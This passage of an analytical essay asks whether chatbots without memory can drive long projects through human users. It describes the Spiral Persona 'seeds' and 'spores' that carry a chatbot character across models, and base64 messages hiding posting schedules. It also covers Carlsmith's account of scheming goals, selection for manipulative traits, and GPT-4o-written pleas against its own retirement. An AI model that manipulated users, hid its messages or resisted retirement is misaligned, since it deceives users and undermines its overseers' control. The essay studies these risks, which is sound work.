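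A later edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) suggests how much the user's skill matters. In its data from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points within the same narrow kind of task, and about four after also controlling for factors such as the model, country and purpose. If success drops by one point per hour, that equals three to five hours of horizon. The comparison may overstate the effect of experience, because people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. It also compares skilled users with less skilled ones rather than with no user. Even so, the difference is much smaller than the 15 hours that separate the chats from the API, and choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest.

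Anthropic (2026) promised to keep tracking the original figures when it published them. Neither the March nor the June 2026 edition gives a new horizon in its main text, and in November Anthropic's page for the index still listed June as its last update. The June edition shows why the chat figure may not apply to newer products. When people used chat or Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) to write a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt, which gives the user far fewer chances to correct the model.

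### A trial with four arms

A proper test would randomly assign the same kinds of task to models working with and without a person, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. The tasks would need clear outcomes and known human completion times. They could be set in a simulated office with email, files and a budget, where either a person or a program can carry out the steps. The testers would divide every run into sessions and clear the model's context after each one.

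| Arm | What connects one session to the next | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | The task description and whatever the model can find in the office | | |
| Model with its own notes | A file the model writes for itself | Model alone | The value of memory |
| Model with a relay | A person who carries out instructions exactly and reports the results | Model with its own notes | The value of a human carrier and executor, minus relay errors |
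| Model with a judge | A person who may also question, change or refuse the advice | Model with a relay | The value of the person's judgement |

The main result would be a 50% horizon for each arm. Because the horizons multiply, the total gain splits neatly into parts:

$$\frac{h_{\text{judge}}}{h_{\text{alone}}} = \frac{h_{\text{notes}}}{h_{\text{alone}}} \times \frac{h_{\text{relay}}}{h_{\text{notes}}} \times \frac{h_{\text{judge}}}{h_{\text{relay}}}$$

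The relay arm is worth having because it separates the effect of human judgement from the effect of careless relaying. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the model has a horizon of 34 steps with its own notes. A person who spoils 1% of handovers and catches no faults reduces it to 23, and one who spoils as many but catches 80% of the faults raises it to 49. Careless relaying cuts the horizon by a third, and judgement then more than doubles it. Without the relay arm, the testers would see only the net increase of less than half and might decide that human judgement hardly matters.

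The testers could also measure each part of the formula directly. To find $q$, they would compare the model's instructions with what the relay did, and the events in the office with what the relay reported. To find $c$, they could occasionally replace good advice with bad and see whether the judge notices and corrects it. They should also count the good advice that judges reject, because a mistaken correction does as much damage as a relay error. The baker, for example, may have been wrong about the smaller shop.

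To measure $p$, researchers could score every run at fixed checkpoints, repeat each task several times, and include short and long versions with the same opening steps, as in Zhao's experiments. If the model did better on the opening steps when a person gave it only a short piece of the task, they would know that the person had made the work easier rather than caught more mistakes.

The testers should also count the time people spend, because a horizon reflects how much human labour an AI can replace, as METR (2026) stresses. If a judge works for 12 hours on a 20-hour task, the model has replaced eight hours at most. The testers also shouldn't measure a task by the number of actions the pair takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a pair that failed more often would seem to have a longer horizon.

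Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. When a judge objects to a piece of advice, the model gets another try, and the extra try alone might be enough for it to succeed. So in the relay arm, the model should sometimes get only a request to try again. Some of the people should also do similar tasks without any AI, because all four arms include the model. If they finish nearly as many tasks as the pairs do, the horizon came from the people, as Barak and Edelman's argument would suggest.

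Expert participants will catch more faults but need the model less. People who couldn't plan the project themselves are more relevant to judging the risk of losing control. The trial would also have to pay participants to come back for each session, so it would measure what a person and a model can do together if the person returns. It wouldn't show how many people would follow the instructions and return without being paid.

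Such a trial would need many runs if the person adds only a little. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 190 runs per arm to distinguish a 24% success rate from a 13% one, but only a dozen or so to distinguish 67% from 13%. Scoring the checkpoints as well as the final results would give testers more information from each run.

### How close existing tests come

Upwork, a freelance marketplace, has run something like the first and last arms. For its Human+Agent Productivity Index, it gave AI agents real fixed-price jobs from its site. Expert freelancers rated whether the agent, working alone, had met all of a job's criteria, then rated the work again after each round of human guidance.

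The gains were large. VentureBeat reported that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, completed 64% of data science and analytics projects alone and 93% with feedback from an expert. Each review took about 20 minutes on average. If these projects were chains of steps with a constant hazard, the feedback removed about 84% of the risk, since

$$1 - \frac{\ln 0.93}{\ln 0.64} \approx 0.84$$

That is almost exactly the share that chat users would have to catch to explain the 19-hour horizon, so that share looks achievable, at least for an expert who reviews a small job carefully.

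But the figure probably overstates the reviewers' contribution, because each round of feedback also gave the agent another attempt, and Upwork didn't test how agents did when they simply tried again without feedback. The gains were also on simple projects. The study left out complex work, on which the agents would have had little chance alone. A reviewer can keep all of a small data analysis in mind, but not six months of decisions about a bakery. Upwork also has a commercial interest in showing that AI needs freelancers.

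*UpBench* (2025), also a benchmark of real-world jobs, tests agents both alone and with a person in the loop. It argues for "centaur evaluations", which score a human and an AI as a team. Team scores are the right measure if people will use models that way, but they don't show whether the person helped by remembering, acting or judging.

Both tests leave out the two middle arms, and neither has a person restart the project days later with the model's context cleared. Upwork could add the missing arms with few other changes. In some runs, its reviewers could pass on the list of unmet criteria without comment. In others, the agent could keep its own notes and receive only a request to continue.

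## Whether people carry out the steps and come back

The baker acted on most of the advice, described the results well enough for the next session, and came back nine times, without being paid or told to. If most people do much less, a chatbot's long plans will usually be abandoned after a few weeks, however well the model can plan.

Suppose that after each session there is some probability that a person acts on the advice, that she returns, and that she then reports accurately what happened. If these probabilities stay the same and don't affect one another, all nine links between ten sessions hold with probability

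$$(p_{\text{act}} \times p_{\text{return}} \times p_{\text{report}})^9$$

For this to reach one half, the product in brackets has to be about 93%, so the three factors must average about 97.5%. The formula is too strict in one way, because an ignored step changes a project without ending it. The baker rented the smaller shop against the chatbot's advice and still opened her bakery. If she hadn't come back to the chatbot, though, its part in the project would have ended.

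People's reasons for cooperating also matter. A technician whose job is to run the next experiment will probably run it even if she thinks it's a waste of time, while the baker could close the chat.

### People who are free to ignore the advice

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the institute's randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Eight of the nine groups talked about their health, careers or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies.

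Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. The hobby group's figure suggests that many people will try a suggestion from almost any friendly conversation, or at least say they did. The trial had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same things anyway. But people were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that they weren't only doing what they had already planned.

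Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no clear relation between these ratings and whether people followed it. But most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues, so the result may not extend to taking out a loan or signing a lease.

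Giving the model personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the model had only some questionnaire answers, not a history of many conversations.

People seem to pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice if it came with a bad justification. This gives some protection against a model that plans badly, but less against one that plans well, since such a model could probably also produce good reasons.

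Results from a single conversation don't show what would happen over ten sessions. If each person had an independent 75.6% chance of following the advice each time, only 8% would follow it all nine times between sessions. At 62%, the share would be just over 1%. If instead the same people always followed the advice, 75.6% would do so all nine times. The real figure is probably in between, because some people are more inclined to take advice than others, but the same person may be willing to change her flour and unwilling to change her shop. The question was also loose enough that someone who took one suggestion out of five could honestly say she had followed the advice.

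### People whose job is to carry out the steps

Laboratory scientists have already carried out a model's instructions over several rounds. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that used GPT-5 to try to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variants. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the measurements, and the best results went into the next prompt. OpenAI kept the prompts fixed and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions so that it could credit the ideas to the model.

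The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original. The five rounds produced only a small part of that gain, so it is weaker support than it seems for the view that people can supply the horizon a model lacks. Those rounds improved one stage of the procedure 2.6-fold. The other stage improved 36-fold after the scientists tested 13 of the model's proposals in a single round and kept the best one. That stage required people to run the tests, but not to come back with results and ask for the next step.

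The rounds also took only one or two days each and had a clear measure of success. Even so, when one of the model's proposals needed an ingredient that the laboratory didn't have, the scientists put it off until a later round.

The people working with Robin, a system of language-model agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse, had more say. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of an eye disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. It searched the literature, suggested a laboratory test and ranked 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five and gave Robin the data. It then proposed a follow-up experiment, which they ran, and more drugs, ten of which they tested. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that nobody had proposed for this disease.

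Ghareeb and colleagues credit Robin with the key intellectual steps, and it chose the direction of the project. But it only outlined the experiments, so the scientists had to work out how to do each one. They also told it what kind of analysis to run on the data and decided when a drug was good enough to end the search. They had built the system, so they had good reason to keep running its experiments and bringing back the results.

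In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had less experienced people carry out the steps. Two junior researchers new to gene editing each did an experiment with step-by-step help from CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning such work. One switched off four genes in cancer cells with around 80% efficiency, and the other switched on two genes. Both succeeded on the first attempt.

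This shows that someone who doesn't already know a method can carry it out by following a model's instructions. It doesn't show that the model was the reason they succeeded, since there were only two people and no comparison group. CRISPR-GPT also relied heavily on human experts, who had written many of its instructions and guidelines. A program kept track of the current step and stored earlier results, so the two researchers didn't have to.

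A randomised trial was much less encouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to the internet alone or to the internet plus the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

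Participants had agreed to turn up, but nobody made them do what the models suggested, so they resemble the baker more than the scientists at Red Queen Bio do. Today's models are far better than those of mid-2025, and the result might well be different now. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did much better with a model than without one on tasks they could do at a computer. The contrast suggests that a good deal can go wrong when inexperienced people carry out sound instructions, although the models' own mistakes caused some of the failures in the laboratory.

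People may not be the ones carrying out the steps for long. In the cloning project, a robot carried out one of GPT-5's variants and achieved 89% of the improvement that human scientists had, though with only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI has since worked with Ginkgo Bioworks on a largely automated laboratory, where people still had to handle reagents and oversee changes to the procedure, according to The Decoder.

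### Working for an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna. As blooloop reports, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

The staff had ordinary reasons to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so doing what Luna asks is also doing what a human employer pays them for. The case shows that people will accept a job in which software gives the instructions, but it gives little evidence about whether they would do the same work for a model if no company employed them.

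Pay didn't guarantee compliance either. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it, and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. This is one employee in one shop, but it is a good example of an AI manager relying on people to remember its policy as well as to enforce it.

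The AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation AI Digest, had no staff to send. It gives several agents their own computers and a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025, four agents set out to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* describes 33 days of work, during which the agents got lost in searches for a venue and invented a mailing list of 93 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that about 25 people came to a park in San Francisco, where they read the story and voted on how it should continue.

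A quarter of the target is quite good for hosts who couldn't attend the event themselves. But going to a park once, out of curiosity, takes very little effort. More than 50 people signed up for a later AI Village event, although AI Digest's *Village Echoes* says that AI Digest's own newsletter helped bring them in. People who sign up also don't always come.

The participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study had asked for help with their own lives, and the park visitors came to enjoy themselves. Both groups did what an AI system suggested because it served something they already wanted. We can't tell from either case whether unpaid people would carry out a long series of steps towards a goal they didn't share. A model with such a goal would have to hide it or find someone to pay the people carrying out the steps.

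### What gets lost in the report

Even a willing person can misinform the model about what happened, which is one source of the relay error $q$ that can cancel out the benefit of her help. Such errors should be easiest to avoid in the laboratory projects, because scientists can upload a machine's measurements instead of describing them.

Robin shows that this isn't enough. Its analysis agent found from the measurements that ripasudil increased the process of interest 7.5-fold, while people who analysed the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses favoured the drug, so the next step would probably have been the same, but a decision about the dose, or about whether to prefer ripasudil to another drug, might have differed. Somebody has to decide which cells to count and which to discard as debris, and reasonable choices can give very different answers.

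The baker made choices like this whenever she described something. "Four dense loaves" could mean that all her bread was bad or that she had mentioned only the failures.

In OpenAI's project, by contrast, an accurate report was misleading. The scientists measured each variant once in the first tests, and the best results shaped the next round. When they later retested the top eight variants, many showed smaller effects. We should expect this when somebody picks the best of several noisy measurements. If ten variants are equally good and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-looking one will on average seem about $1.5\sigma$ better than it is. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" dynamic, in which one lucky result could carry a whole family of variants into later rounds. A baker who tells a chatbot about her best week of sales would mislead it in the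 same way, even though her figures are correct.

People also change the steps they carry out, and the next plan may go wrong if they don't mention it. Robin suggested a particular material for its test, but the researchers used another because it was easier to get. They wrote the change down because they knew it mattered. A beginner who swaps an ingredient may not think it worth mentioning, and a model with an empty context has no information that would reveal the swap.

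Hospitals face a version of this problem at every change of shift. In I-PASS, a handover method examined in a large 2014 hospital study, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, briefly summarizes the case, and lists the remaining tasks and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. A chatbot user could similarly ask the chatbot to describe her situation before it gives advice, which would reveal some of what she had left out. But handovers are part of doctors' training and work, and the incoming doctor can also see the patient. Nobody seems to have measured how much ordinary people leave out when they bring a chatbot up to date on their situation.

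### Coming back for the next step

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often people bring the same project back to a chatbot across sessions, either. The closest precedent is web search. *Capturing, Documenting and Visualizing Search Contexts for building Multimedia Corpora* (2015) cites a study in which 58.8% of information-gathering sessions involved tasks that people repeated at least once. So people do return to unfinished tasks without anyone telling them to, at least when it takes only a few minutes.

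Within a single conversation, people mostly build on the previous task. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) classified 57% of users' messages as extending or deepening that task, and only 12.5% as starting a completely new one. But longer conversations are also more likely to fail. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Failed conversations had about six user messages on average, twice as many as successful ones. One participant stopped after a long coding session because "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting".

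The extra messages probably didn't cause the failures, since hard tasks need more of them. The pattern is still a problem for long projects, because people most need the next piece of advice when the last one hasn't worked, which is also when they are most tempted to give up. The baker faced this in week 14, when her permit had been refused and she had already paid for an oven.

*Conversation Coach* (2026) reports on a voice-based AI system that a large organisation offered to all its managers for practising difficult conversations with their staff. They held more than 54,000 sessions in six months, but only 22% of users came back after their first session. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a manager with one awkward conversation to prepare for may have needed only one session. Use rose to four times its average level in the two weeks before performance reviews were due, which suggests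 that people return when they have a deadline of their own to meet.

Studies that enrol people get very different figures:

| Group | How many came back | Why they came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luettgau and colleagues' participants | About 95% for a second session, two to three weeks later | They had joined a study |
| Hong and colleagues' participants | 84% for at least 35 of 39 sessions | They had joined a study |
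| Users of *Conversation Coach* | 22% at least once in six months | They chose to |

In Hong and colleagues' study, participants with a model became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. They kept attending, but people at home with the same doubts could have stopped opening the chat.

Some people keep using chatbots for much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 331 still used chatbots. The share of the original group still using them was therefore between 28%, if everyone who didn't answer had stopped, and 91%, if none of them had. But these people had come for company, which doesn't require them to carry out any steps.

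The heaviest users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over hundreds of conversations within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These users and their troubles were unusual, and the correlation doesn't show that romance kept them talking. But it raises the possibility that attachment brings some people back to a chatbot whose advice isn't much use.

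Companies publish many other figures on how long they keep their users. OpenAI says that groups of ChatGPT users become more active over time. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that some people who had left DeepSeek's models returned after two or three months. These figures count visits to a product, so someone who asks for a budget in March and a birthday poem in April is recorded as returning even if she never went back to the budget. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people whose first few sessions were more varied went on using a chatbot for longer, so the users who stay longest may be those with many small tasks.

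A good record of earlier work seems to make returning more worthwhile. In *Search Timelines* (2025), people started a complex web search and resumed it in a later session. Those with an ordinary search page spent about a minute longer on the second session than on the first, while those who could see a timeline of their earlier searches spent over five minutes longer. The timeline group may have spent some of that time reading the timeline, but they also reported being more engaged and learning more. The baker's plan on the wall may have helped her in the same way, by showing her that she was halfway through something.

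For people who are free to stop, coming back is the weakest of the three links. Someone with an 80% chance of returning after each session has only a 13% chance of reaching the tenth. She can correct a skipped step or a poor report only if she returns. An employer can usually get paid people to turn up and follow instructions, so the report becomes the weakest link, as the fourfold difference between the two analyses of ripasudil suggests. An unpaid person will mostly keep coming back because she wants the result, so a chatbot that steered the baker away from her bakery would weaken her main reason to return.

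## Whether an aim can last across sessions without being stored in the model

The baker's ten sessions added up to one project because she wanted a bakery, and the chatbot didn't need an aim of its own. A long chain of sessions raises a concern about loss of control only if it keeps moving toward an outcome the person didn't choose. That requires sessions that start from different texts to push the person toward the same outcome.

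Even a small push can add up over many sessions. Suppose each session nudges her one step towards a bigger business or one step towards a smaller one. If the direction is random, $n$ sessions will typically move her about $\sqrt{n}$ steps either way. If each nudge has a 60% chance of favouring the bigger business, the sessions also move her an average of $0.2n$ steps towards it. After ten sessions, the bias accounts for two steps and chance for about three, so she probably wouldn't notice the bias. After 100 sessions, the bias accounts for 20 steps and chance for only about ten.

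### Four ways to keep a direction

The most ordinary source of a steady direction is the person's own goal, which the baker restated in each session.

A direction could also come from the model's fixed tendencies. The chatbot favoured the larger shop in session 3 and suggested selling cakes in session 8, and either would have made the business bigger. Two suggestions are very weak evidence of a bias towards growth. But if training had left such a bias in the model's weights, which are the same in every session, the chatbot would keep making suggestions like these even though the model stored nothing about this bakery or its own earlier suggestions.

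Text from one session can steer the next. If the plan on the baker's wall included a move to bigger premises in the second year, and she typed the plan in each time, later advice would build on the move even if the model had no general bias towards growth. She could take the plan to another company's chatbot and the direction would go with it. (Mallen's worry about values spreading through stored memory is a version of this.)

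Finally, selection can make a tone more common across sessions without any plan. Imagine that 1,000 people start projects with a chatbot, and 100 of the conversations happen to take a flattering tone. If 90% of the flattered people return after each session and 70% of the others do, about 39 flattered people and 36 others will reach the tenth session. Flattering conversations will have gone from a tenth of the total to just over half, although no conversation changed its tone. The flattering text can also spread to new users if people share it.

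| What keeps the direction | Example | What should end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's goal | She wants to open a bakery | She changes her mind |
| The model's fixed tendencies | It favours growth in every session | She switches to a model without that bias |
| Text carried forward | Her plan includes bigger premises | She leaves that line out |
| Selection | Flattered owners keep coming back | Flattery stops affecting who returns |

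### Goals that reach past a training episode

A model with a long-term goal would be more worrying than one with a bias towards growth. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains how training on short tasks could produce such a goal. He distinguishes two meanings of *episode*. One is whatever unit seems natural to the developers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The other, which he calls the *incentivized episode*, is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, this period may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because nothing that happens after training can affect the weights.

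Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that aims to collect as many coins as possible over all time might score just as well, in which case training would not select against that aim. Carlsmith compares this to people who care about the next trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion. One reason to expect such goals is that a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. A long-term goal that arose this way would be the kind of accident Barak and Edelman allowed for.

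A stateless model with a general goal in its weights would bring that goal to every session without any notes. But the weights would hold only the goal, so in each session the model would have to work out from the user's messages which advice served it, and it might choose a different approach each time. A goal like winning the user's approval would easily persist, since the model can pursue it afresh in any conversation. A plan that needs particular steps in sessions 3, 6 and 9 would probably fail unless something recorded it.

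Developers can also be wrong about the time horizon over which their training optimizes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call the second incentive *hidden* if the system doesn't act on it, and they investigate what causes a system to start acting on it.

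Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set up agents to maximize only the present reward, and with ordinary training the agents learned to defect, as intended.

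They then added a selection loop. Several agents learned in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the best 20% replaced the worst 20%. With this loop, the agents often cooperated, even though each one's training still counted only the present reward. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely. The agents cooperated even when selection followed every step, which left no longer period to optimise over. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now most likely cooperated last time too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the loop compares scores. Agents trained with Q-learning, another common algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any selection loop.

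A company runs this kind of loop when it tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the most returning users. Even if each version learned only from ratings of single replies, the company could end up with one that gives slightly worse advice in a way that brings users back later.

How far this goes in practice is uncertain. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where the selection loop made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems can't find this strategy. But they had built the simulation so that each recommendation changed its readers' interests, and the recommender was a very small network. As a remedy, they proposed repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own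 earlier choices. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Carlsmith expects selection of this kind to be much weaker than ordinary training, and he mostly ignores it when estimating whether a model will scheme. That seems reasonable for his question, but a weak pressure might still affect which conversational habits become common among hundreds of millions of users, as the calculation about flattery suggests.

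### Seeds, spores and copied messages

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were getting people to do. She had started from reports of psychosis among chatbot users but decided that most of what she was seeing was something else. Her cases show what people will carry from one session to another.

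In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with its own name. The user then began posting on the character's behalf, often with text the chatbot had written. The characters in different cases had a lot in common, including a fascination with spirals, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. She had recorded 115 cases by September 2025 and guessed the total was between 2,000 and 10,000.

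*Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update for the AI education nonprofit CivAI, reports that about 30% of these users started a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. If that share applies to her 115 cases, it comes to about 35 people. Lopez thought most of them weren't the kind of people who would otherwise have started one.

The users had two main ways of passing a character on. *Seeds* are short prompts, usually a paragraph or two, that call up a character of this kind in a new chat. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and about half worked. *Spores* are longer packages of information about one character, which its user can load into a new chat or another company's model. The guides that circulated for making spores were detailed enough for people with no technical background to follow.

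A commenter on the post had independently worked out much the same method. This user had been copying whole transcripts from one model to another, and then asked the chatbot to condense its character into a short text. By the user's account, this text brought back the same character in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason before they answer tended to drop it. The user acted as the carrier by moving the compressed state into systems that had not produced it.

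Users also copied messages between their chatbots so that two characters could talk. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user joked. In one exchange, the messages switched to base64, an encoding that looks like a meaningless string of letters and digits. Lopez decoded them and found, among other things, a schedule for posting on three websites and a first task for recruits, which was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. She presumes the two users no longer knew what they were copying. If so, they were like the person in Yudkowsky's example who retypes a DNA sequence. It isn't clear that anyone followed the schedule, and Lopez found the plans of this sort that she came across "very silly," with little attempt at realism.

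The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It had been out since May 2024, but Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. She suspects that an update to the model on 27 March caused the rise. OpenAI's 10 April announcement of a feature that let ChatGPT draw on past chats came slightly too late to explain it, though users often credited that feature. Other models could continue a character once somebody had brought it to them.

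After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half of the accounts Lopez was following stopped posting about spirals, according to CivAI. The drop suggests that the model's own tendencies had been sustaining many of the cases, though the other half of the accounts continued. The test is also imperfect because paying users got GPT-4o back within days and because people give up most hobbies eventually.

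### Whose direction was it?

Lopez could only find people who posted. Somebody whose chatbot encouraged posting was far more likely to end up in her sample than somebody who talked to a similar character in private, so spreading will look more typical than it is. One commenter pointed out that most people write almost nothing online. If the characters didn't make their users post more than usual, the true number of cases could be above a million. ChatGPT also had roughly 800 million users at the time, so even 10,000 cases would be one in 80,000, and almost any odd behaviour will turn up somewhere in a group that large.

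The similarity between the cases is harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't require a message to pass from person to person. One commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information, because the other protein could already take that shape. In the same way, a seed might only trigger something that training had put into many models. Anthropic had already found that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards mysticism, sometimes with rows of spiral symbols. Other commenters noted that the training data for Claude models of that generation ended before April 2025, so the models couldn't have learned this tendency from the Reddit posts.

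In a few informal trials, another reader gave two models, Qwen3 and o3, text from a program that produces random New Age phrases, and both gave mystical replies. A word-by-word scramble of two mystical books had no such effect. So the trigger needs to be coherent, but it apparently doesn't need to come from an earlier character. The trials tested only the tone of the first replies, not whether a character would last.

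Users may also have copied one another, since many seeds were public. Lopez had some evidence against this. Several users were upset to find what they took to be their private insights in other people's posts, and most paid little attention to anyone else's chatbot. She still wasn't sure how much of the shared vocabulary had arisen independently.

The most important objection concerns what the users believed. One critic asked readers to imagine an account of Christianity that described it as an unusual kind of text that copies itself by infecting people, and never mentioned what Christians think is true. If the users believed that a conscious being needed their help, it was natural for them to post its messages, which the critic called misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that most users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but she thought the chatbots had also fed their sense of being important,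 and that a harmful relationship is still harmful when the user's motives are good.

A user who sincerely wants to help may have got the belief behind that wish from the chatbot, so the project can be both the person's own goal and the chatbot's doing. Lopez conceded in the comments that agency is very hard to establish, because most of the evidence fits an agentic human as well as an agentic AI. She added that the human wouldn't have to be very agentic to do what these users did.

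In her cases, the best-supported explanation is that text carries the aim from one session to the next. People saved descriptions of a character, loaded them into new sessions and new models, and got something recognisably similar back. One commenter quoted an analysis of the post, written by the Chinese language model Kimi K2, that located the persistence "in the user's clipboard and Reddit history", which is a fair description of a stateless model with a human carrier. There is also good evidence that the model's fixed tendencies played a part, since the same themes kept recurring on GPT-4o and became rarer when it was withdrawn. The users' own goals explain why they kept saving and reloading the descriptions.

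But in Lopez's cases, mostly a character with some favourite themes lasted across sessions. A rough description is enough to preserve a character, because each session only has to produce more of the same. Pursuing a distant outcome requires a record of what has worked and what comes next, and the cases contain little sign of anyone making progress toward such an outcome.

### A test for selection

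Selection is harder to confirm. Seeds that include a request to spread them will be copied more often than seeds that don't, as with chain letters, even if nobody intends this. A sample of public posts would be full of such seeds in any case, so finding them there proves little.

A follow-up essay in 2026 proposed a more useful test, based on the study of parasites. A parasite that depends on a long relationship with its host has to limit the damage it does, while one that jumps quickly to new hosts does not. If selection is at work, the characters should likewise split into types, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public posting, and these types should reach different kinds of people. Features that help with copying, such as pleas for continuity, should last, while decoration such as the spirals should change. The essay argued that if the characters still looked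 much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection.

As of late 2026, no published comparison settles the matter. The limited evidence leans against strong selection. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety had the impression that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. One reader of the essay argued that new cases had stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone, as we would expect if the behaviour belonged to that model rather than to a pattern that can move between models. A small, shrinking population also goes through few rounds of copying, so selection may not have had time to have much effect.

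Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by changing one thing at a time. They could give the same spore to several models, give one model the spore with the pleas for continuity removed, and let some users restart with no saved text. Lopez considered a trial introducing people to seeds, but she worried that a proper warning would put off the people most likely to be affected. Much of the work could use simulated users instead, at least to test what effect the text has without a believer to carry it.

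### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Selection can also act on whole models, because companies decide which ones to keep. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports that they argued GPT-4o's tone and consistency made it uniquely valuable. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. An OpenAI employee known as roon later wrote that he was getting messages asking for its return, many "clearly written by 4o".

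Here people carried a model's text to the company that controlled the model, and the company did what the text asked. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found this successful tactic by luck, and later became less sure. But someone who wants a model back and uses it for most of their writing will naturally use it to write the complaint. So although the messages show who drafted the wording, they don't show whose idea it was to complain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) doesn't settle this either, but it cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be a safety problem whether or not the model aimed to prevent its retirement.

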